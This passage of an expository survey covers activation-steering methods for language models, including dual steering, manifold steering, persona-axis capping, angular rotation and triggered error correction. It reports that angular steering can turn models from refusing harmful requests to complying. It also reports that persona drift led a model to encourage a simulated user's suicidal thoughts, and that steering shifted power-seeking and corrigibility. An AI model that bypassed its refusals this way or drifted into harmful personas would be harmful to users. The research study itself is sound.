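If two normal distributions have means of 300 and 700 and standard deviations of 100, the midpoint of the first line is a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. Their ordinary average has two peaks and a standard deviation of about 224. This implies that the straight path of Sarfati and colleagues should have kept the right width. But the formula doesn't apply exactly, because they steered before the final normalisation and a real model's outputs are only roughly normal.

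Now let $\beta$ be a linear probe for a concept. Linear steering adds $\beta$ to $\lambda$. Park and colleagues' method, dual steering, adds it to the other coordinates:

$$\phi(\lambda_t)=\phi(\lambda_0)+t\beta.$$

They prove that this is the least disruptive way to reach a given probe reading. They measure the change in the predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For softmax predictions it equals

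$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\lambda_0}\,\|\,P_\lambda)=A(\lambda)-A(\lambda_0)-\phi(\lambda_0)\cdot(\lambda-\lambda_0),$$

where $A$ is the logarithm of the softmax's normalising sum. Its gradient with respect to $\lambda$ is $\phi(\lambda)-\phi(\lambda_0)$. If we minimise the divergence among all activations with the reading $\beta\cdot\lambda=c$, the gradient at the minimum must be a multiple of $\beta$, and this is exactly the equation for dual steering.

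The theorem's second part is about other concepts. Suppose the concept is gender, and group the words into pairs such as "father" and "mother", leaving words like "friend" unpaired. Two further assumptions are needed: the probe reading alone determines the probability of the female word within a pair, and this probability is the same for every pair. The divergence then splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{all words})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{pairs and unpaired words})+m_0\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{gender}),$$

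where $m_0$ is the total probability of the paired words before steering. The last term is the same for every activation with the chosen reading. Minimising the whole divergence therefore also minimises the change in how probability is shared among "parent", "friend" and the other alternatives.

In practice, the method takes many small steps, each of which solves

$$\operatorname{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda]\,\Delta\lambda=\varepsilon\beta.$$

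In the earlier example with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", where all four words are equally likely at first, this gives a step along $(1,-1)$, the vector that changed gender without making French more likely. The causal inner product used the covariance of the whole vocabulary, while dual steering uses the covariance under the current predictions, so the steering direction can change from prompt to prompt. If the model gives "father" a probability near 1, this covariance is almost zero along the difference between "father" and "mother", and the equation may have no solution. In that case, Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance.

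They tested the method on Gemma 3 4B and on MetaCLIP 2, a model that matches images to text. For a prompt ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", they steered the next word towards third-person verbs. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while linear steering gave much of it to unrelated words such as "to" along the way. When they steered a caption about a cat towards "dog", linear steering temporarily made an image with both animals the top match.

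Dual steering preserved the other concepts better across the tests, although linear steering sometimes came close when its direction was a difference between average activations. The assumption about the probe is strict, and real probes may not meet it. The theorem also covers only the final softmax, whereas researchers usually steer in middle layers.

### Learning the geometry without labels

Manifold steering requires the answer to every training question and the order of the answers. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) try to remove both requirements. They train a small network to map activations into a space where distances match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. The network's derivatives give an approximate pullback metric, and they steer along the shortest paths under that metric. The method still needs a list of the possible answers,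 such as the names of the seven days.

They repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns of the table show the target answer's probability at the end of the path.

| Task | Distance from natural outputs, straight line | Distance, spline | Distance, learned metric | Target, straight line and spline | Target, learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
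| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 4.9% | 20.2% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 12.8% | 46.7% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 13.8% | 78.5% |

The learned paths were more natural for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages. A low distance can also mean steering did very little, since an unchanged output is natural. This may explain why the straight line and the spline scored well on ages, where they barely moved the model towards the target.

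More surprisingly, the spline was no better than the straight line, contrary to the results of Wurgaft and colleagues. In the weekday test, the most likely token was a weekday at only 4–5% of the points on either path, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth transitions from day to day. The two experiments used different versions of Llama, which may be part of the reason. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it's uncertain how large the spline's advantage is outside the original experiments.

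The advantage of the learned metric is uncertain too. The straight line and the spline changed only the 64-dimensional part of the activation, but the learned path replaced all 4,096 numbers. Doing so would probably have a stronger effect even along a straight line, and Oozeer and colleagues list that comparison as future work. None of the versions of their method that they restricted to 64 dimensions did better than the straight line.

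For weekdays, they also calculated the pullback metric directly from the model's derivatives. The resulting paths differed from the learned ones by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. This suggests that the network approximates the metric well, although the paths would also agree if both sets stayed close to a straight line.

### Replacing an activation and adding to it

Replacing an activation with a point on the curve deletes whatever else the activation contained. Suppose the first two coordinates hold the weekday circle and the third holds the topic of the sentence. The centroid for Monday is (1, 0, 0), and we want to move a prompt's activation, (1.1, 0, 0.5), to the point (0, 1, 0) on the circle. Replacing the activation with that point sets the third coordinate to 0 and loses the topic. We can keep the topic by instead adding the difference between the target and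 the Monday centroid, (−1, 1, 0), which gives (0.1, 1, 0.5).

Gupta and colleagues steer by addition for this reason. If $a$ is the prompt's activation, $c$ the centroid of its own day and $s(u)$ the target point on the spline, they use

$$x=a+s(u)-c.$$

The new activation is as far from the target point as the old one was from its centroid, so it may lie off the curve, and a shift that works for the centroid may not work for every prompt.

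Replacing an activation near the end of the network is fine for an experiment on a one-word answer. It would be a poor way to steer a long reply, because each activation also holds information about the sentence so far, which replacement can erase. A change that works by replacement may not work when it is added to the existing activation instead.

### Traits and personas in open-ended text

Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion among the concepts on which manifold steering has not yet been tested. These concepts have no ordered set of one-word answers to which a curve could be fitted. Two other studies apply curved steering to this kind of behaviour.

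*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses kernel PCA, which is PCA on the activation's entries and their products. A straight step in this larger space corresponds to a curved one among activations. In a simplified example, each number $x$ is represented by the pair $(x, x^2)$. The numbers 1 and 3 become (1, 1) and (3, 9), and the midpoint of these pairs is (2, 5). No number has that pair, and the closest match is about 2.22. The method similarly steers in the larger space and finds an activation that approximately matches the result. It then adds back the part of the original activation that kernel PCA did not capture, which avoids the main problem with replacement.

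They compared this with linear steering on Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini. The first four rows show the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the target answer to two-choice questions. The remaining rows show the increase in a judge model's rating of open-ended replies, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
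| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight two-choice comparisons but in only three of the eight open-ended ones, with one tie. The largest gap, for corrigibility in Phi, may partly reflect a weak baseline. Linear steering hardly affected any of Phi's two-choice answers, and steering strengths aren't directly comparable between the two spaces.

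Raval and colleagues also found that different clusters of corrigibility activations needed different steering vectors. Their method adapts to this, but a method that chose one of several straight vectors for each prompt could do the same. So the result doesn't show that the activations lie on a smooth curve.

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, steer between whole personas, such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician who prioritizes harmony". They recorded the average activations for about 2,000 personas in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and linked each persona to its nearest neighbours. The shortest route through these links, smoothed with a spline, gives a path between any two personas. The method adds points from this path to the model's activations instead of replacing the activations.

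To test the geometry, Xu and colleagues checked whether a persona was closer to one that behaved similarly than to one that behaved very differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time and their path distance 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the improvement came from giving more weight to directions in which personas rarely vary, which raised the score to 64.3% without curved paths. Curvature also seems to help, but even the best measure was wrong in almost a third of these fairly easy comparisons.

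They report that steering along the curved path produced more coherent intermediate personas than steering along a straight line, mainly where the path was much longer than the line. Their main coherence score is the average similarity between a persona's replies in a conversation, so a persona that kept repeating itself would score well. They also used questionnaires, other benchmarks and human ratings of naturalness, which are better suited to detecting repetition.

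## Interventions triggered by the current activation

A fixed steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, even when the model is already behaving as intended. A triggered intervention first measures where the activation lies relative to a reference region, such as the range that ordinary answers occupy, and changes it only past some threshold:

$$h\leftarrow h+\Delta(h)\ \text{ if } s(h)>\tau,\qquad\text{otherwise leave } h \text{ unchanged.}$$

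Here $s(h)$ measures how far the activation has deviated, $\tau$ is the threshold and $\Delta(h)$ is the correction. Researchers estimate all three from recorded activations. The aim is to keep the benefits of steering while doing less damage to the model's other behaviour.

### A map of personas

A chat model normally answers as a helpful assistant, but it can also play other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped these characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as editor and ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role to a shared list of questions. As with persona vectors, they used a judge model to discard answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role. They then applied PCA to the role vectors.

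In all three models, the first component had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and roles such as consultant and reviewer at the other. Each model's default answers lay almost at the consultant end, but nearer the middle of the other main components. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for default answers minus the average of the role vectors. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component.

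Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its real name. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Models also move along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end when helping with code, but drifted away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. The further a model was from the assistant end after one answer, the more often it complied with a harmful request in the next ($|r|$ = 0.39–0.52). However, the "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon complied more often, so the axis measures distance from the usual persona and only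 indirectly the risk of harm. Models may also drift more during coding than these conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models on transcripts of long coding sessions and found substantial persona drift in some of them.

### Capping the Assistant Axis

Activation capping prevents this drift by setting a minimum reading along the axis. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, the update is

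$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0).$$

In the first section's example, the activation $(3,1,2)$ had a reading of 2.6 along $(0.6,0.8,0)$. With a threshold of 4, capping adds 1.4 times that direction, which gives $(3.84,2.12,2)$ and a reading of 4. Capping leaves an activation with a reading of 5 unchanged.

Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of readings over 912,000 recorded answers, which included both default answers and role-play. They applied the cap at every token, in eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama. On prompts that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. (Anthropic's summary of the research gives roughly 50%.) They also replayed a conversation in which Llama had drifted and encouraged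 a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, Llama acknowledged the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

The 60% figure is probably a little too high, because Lu and colleagues chose the best layers and threshold using the same kinds of tests. Without steering, these prompts worked 65–89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave at least a quarter of them working.

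Capping probably also raises many ordinary activations, because its threshold, the 25th percentile, is close to the average reading for default answers. The problem is worse outside English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed Qwen's axis separately in 31 languages. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two English runs. In all 30 other languages, the average default activation lay below the English threshold, so an English cap would alter normal behaviour, most of all in languages with little text on the web.

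Training can also shift a model along the axis without the axis controlling the trained behaviour. *Social Priors* (2026) applied the published cap to versions of Qwen trained to hold particular views about AI users. This training had shifted the models away from the assistant end, but capping did not change how strongly they endorsed the views.

### Rotation within a plane

Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length. Typical lengths grow from layer to layer, so a strength that works at one layer may be too weak or too strong at another. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) avoids this by rotating the activation within a fixed plane.

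To steer refusal, they subtract the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones at each layer. The difference most similar to those at other layers becomes the first direction of the plane, $b_1$. PCA on all the differences supplies a second direction, which they make perpendicular to the first to get $b_2$. If $p$ is the projection of $h$ onto this plane, rotating to an angle $\theta$ gives

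$$h_{\text{new}}=h-p+\|p\|\,(\cos\theta\; b_1+\sin\theta\; b_2).$$

For example, let $h=(3,4,12)$ and let the first two axes span the plane. The projection $(3,4,0)$ has length 5, so rotating to 90 degrees gives $(0,5,12)$. The length is 13 before and after. Adding $(0,5,0)$ instead would give $(3,9,12)$, with length 15.3. After normalisation to length 1, the third coordinate would be 0.78, compared with 0.92 for the original and rotated activations.

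The adaptive version adds a trigger, and rotates only activations with a positive reading along $b_1$. It would rotate $(3,4,12)$ but leave $(-3,4,12)$ alone.

Vu and Nguyen tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. As they turned the target angle through a full circle, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing. The larger models wrote coherent text with or without the trigger. The two 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text without it, and the trigger largely prevented this. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

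### Manifold-Guided Attention Steering

A model can make one mistake in an otherwise correct solution, and steering it constantly might spoil the correct steps. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) therefore try to detect and correct errors as the model writes. Their method, MAGS, works on the outputs of individual attention heads.

They sample up to eight solutions to each training problem and keep the problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. For problem $i$, they average a head's output over all tokens of the incorrect solutions and subtract the same average for the correct ones:

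$$\delta_i=\mu_{\text{wrong},i}-\mu_{\text{right},i}.$$

Both averages come from the same problem, so subtracting one from the other mostly removes the problem's topic. The differences are stacked into a matrix, and a singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA, finds the $k$ perpendicular directions that best capture them. These directions are the rows of a matrix $B$ and span the head's error subspace.

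During generation, each new head output $a$ gets a proximity score,

$$d=\|B(a-\mu)\|^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average output over all correct solutions. The threshold is a chosen percentile of the scores in correct solutions. If the score exceeds it, MAGS removes some or all of the error component:

$$a\leftarrow a-\alpha\,B^\top B(a-\mu),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

Suppose the head output has three dimensions, the error subspace consists of the first two, $\mu=(1,0,2)$ and the threshold is 9.

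| Head output $a$ | $a-\mu$ | Score | Output after MAGS, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 3) | (3, 4, 1) | 25 | (1, 0, 3) |
| (2, 1, 9) | (1, 1, 7) | 2 | (2, 1, 9) |
| (−2, −4, 3) | (−3, −4, 1) | 25 | (1, 0, 3) |

The second output is the furthest from the average, but most of that distance lies outside the error subspace, so MAGS ignores it. The third deviates in the opposite direction from the first and gets the same correction, because squaring discards the sign. If errors usually move the head towards $(3,4)$, the method is changing an output that looks less like an error than the average does.

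The error subspace and the set of corrected outputs are both flat, despite the name. Because the threshold is a percentile, some steps in correct solutions will trigger a correction. At the 95th percentile, for instance, a correct solution of 300 tokens would trigger about 15 corrections per head.

Li and colleagues select the heads whose scores best separate correct from incorrect solutions, and apply the correction to only one or three of those heads. They compare MAGS on Llama 3.1 8B with inference-time intervention, angular steering, and contrastive decoding, which compares the predictions of a larger and a smaller model. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming problems.

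| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47.8% | 86.0% | 56.1% | 56.2% |
| Inference-time intervention | 49.8% | 85.5% | 57.3% | 54.8% |
| Angular steering | 50.6% | 85.7% | 59.1% | 54.6% |
| Contrastive decoding | 49.2% | 85.8% | 59.1% | 55.5% |
| MAGS | 53.0% | 86.7% | 60.4% | 57.4% |

MAGS has the highest score in every column, but most of the margins are small. On HumanEval, it solves seven more of the 164 problems than the unsteered model. On all four benchmarks, the 95% confidence intervals for MAGS and the unsteered model overlap, although a paired comparison on the same problems would be more sensitive.

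The largest gain, on MATH-500, also depends on the settings. With $\alpha=1$, MAGS reached 53.0%, but with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 it scored 49.2–50.2%, about the same as the two fixed steering methods at their best settings. Li and colleagues compared settings on MATH-500 itself, so the 53.0% is the best of several results on the test problems, as are the scores for the two fixed methods.

On Gemma 4 E4B, inference-time intervention matched MAGS on GSM8K and came within 0.2 points of it on MATH-500. But on HumanEval, inference-time intervention lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 46.3%, while MAGS raised it to 60.4%. The best argument for MAGS may therefore be that it does less harm where a fixed vector disrupts the output.

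### The trigger, the subspace and the heads

MAGS differs from the fixed steering methods in when it acts, what it changes and which heads it changes, so its benchmark results can't show which difference matters. The published ablation varies only the strength and the number of heads. Li and colleagues tested both one head and three at two strengths, and one head did exactly as well as three each time. To find the source of the gain, researchers would need to apply the same correction at every token, then repeat the experiment with random subspaces and random heads.

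The trigger may matter less in MAGS than in other methods, because a projection removes only the error component already in an activation, while a fixed vector moves every activation equally far. In the three-dimensional example, any output below the threshold has an error component of length 3 or less, so the correction would be fairly small even without a trigger. Small changes at hundreds of tokens could still add up, so the experiment would be worth running.

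For fixed vectors, there is good evidence that a trigger helps. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, trained a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish toxic from harmless text, and used its probability $g(h)$ to scale an existing steering method $T$:

$$h\leftarrow(1-g(h))\,h+g(h)\,T(h).$$

This trigger is gradual rather than a sharp threshold. The comparison tested each method with and without it, allowing the same limited loss of fluency and general knowledge. On Qwen 2.5 7B, contrastive activation addition lowered the toxicity rate from 29.4% to 14.2% alone and to 9.8% with the trigger. Adding the trigger reduced toxicity further in all nine combinations of three steering methods and three models. Because the trigger spares harmless text, one can steer toxic text harder for the same overall damage.

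The earlier CAST method switches steering fully on or off, while *GAPS* (2026) applies the trigger separately to each dimension at each step.

Choosing where to intervene can matter more than adapting the intervention to the input. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) adjusts selected entries of the activation in proportion to their current values. With this method, Gemma 2 9B averaged 84.0% accuracy on reasoning and mathematics questions. Selecting the entries at random lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, while replacing the proportional change with a fixed vector lowered it by 1.9.

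Two studies found that steering selected attention heads works better than steering random ones. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), steering a random half of the heads worked substantially worse than steering selected heads and made the output collapse about 17 times as often. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports that steering random heads did not reproduce the gains from steering selected heads on questions about the positions of objects in images.

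The evidence is less encouraging for reasoning errors, which MAGS targets. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that require trying different routes and backtracking. By the end of a solution, linear probes predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of about 0.94. But steering along the probe directions, differences of means or directly optimised vectors didn't consistently improve the answers, whether the heads were chosen deliberately or at random. At best, steering corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 or 4 others wrong. The experiments used fixed vectors in a tiny model, so a triggered correction might still work in a larger one.

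Knowing when to intervene may not be enough to improve results. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) introduced a vector that discourages a reasoning model from rechecking its work. The vector shortened answers to GSM8K problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, but on competition problems accuracy fell by 3–7 points. A probe could predict fairly well which checks would turn a wrong answer into a right one (AUC 0.84), but neither of the two selective versions of the intervention tested achieved a better balance between length and accuracy.

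A trigger can also limit steering when an activation is unfamiliar. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens its intervention as a prompt's activation gets further from the reference data, and switches it off beyond the most extreme reference example, because a correction learned from one set of prompts may not suit a very different one. MAGS lacks this safeguard because its score covers only the error subspace. If the first head output in the example had been $(4,4,300)$, it would have received the same correction, although nothing like it had occurred in the training solutions.
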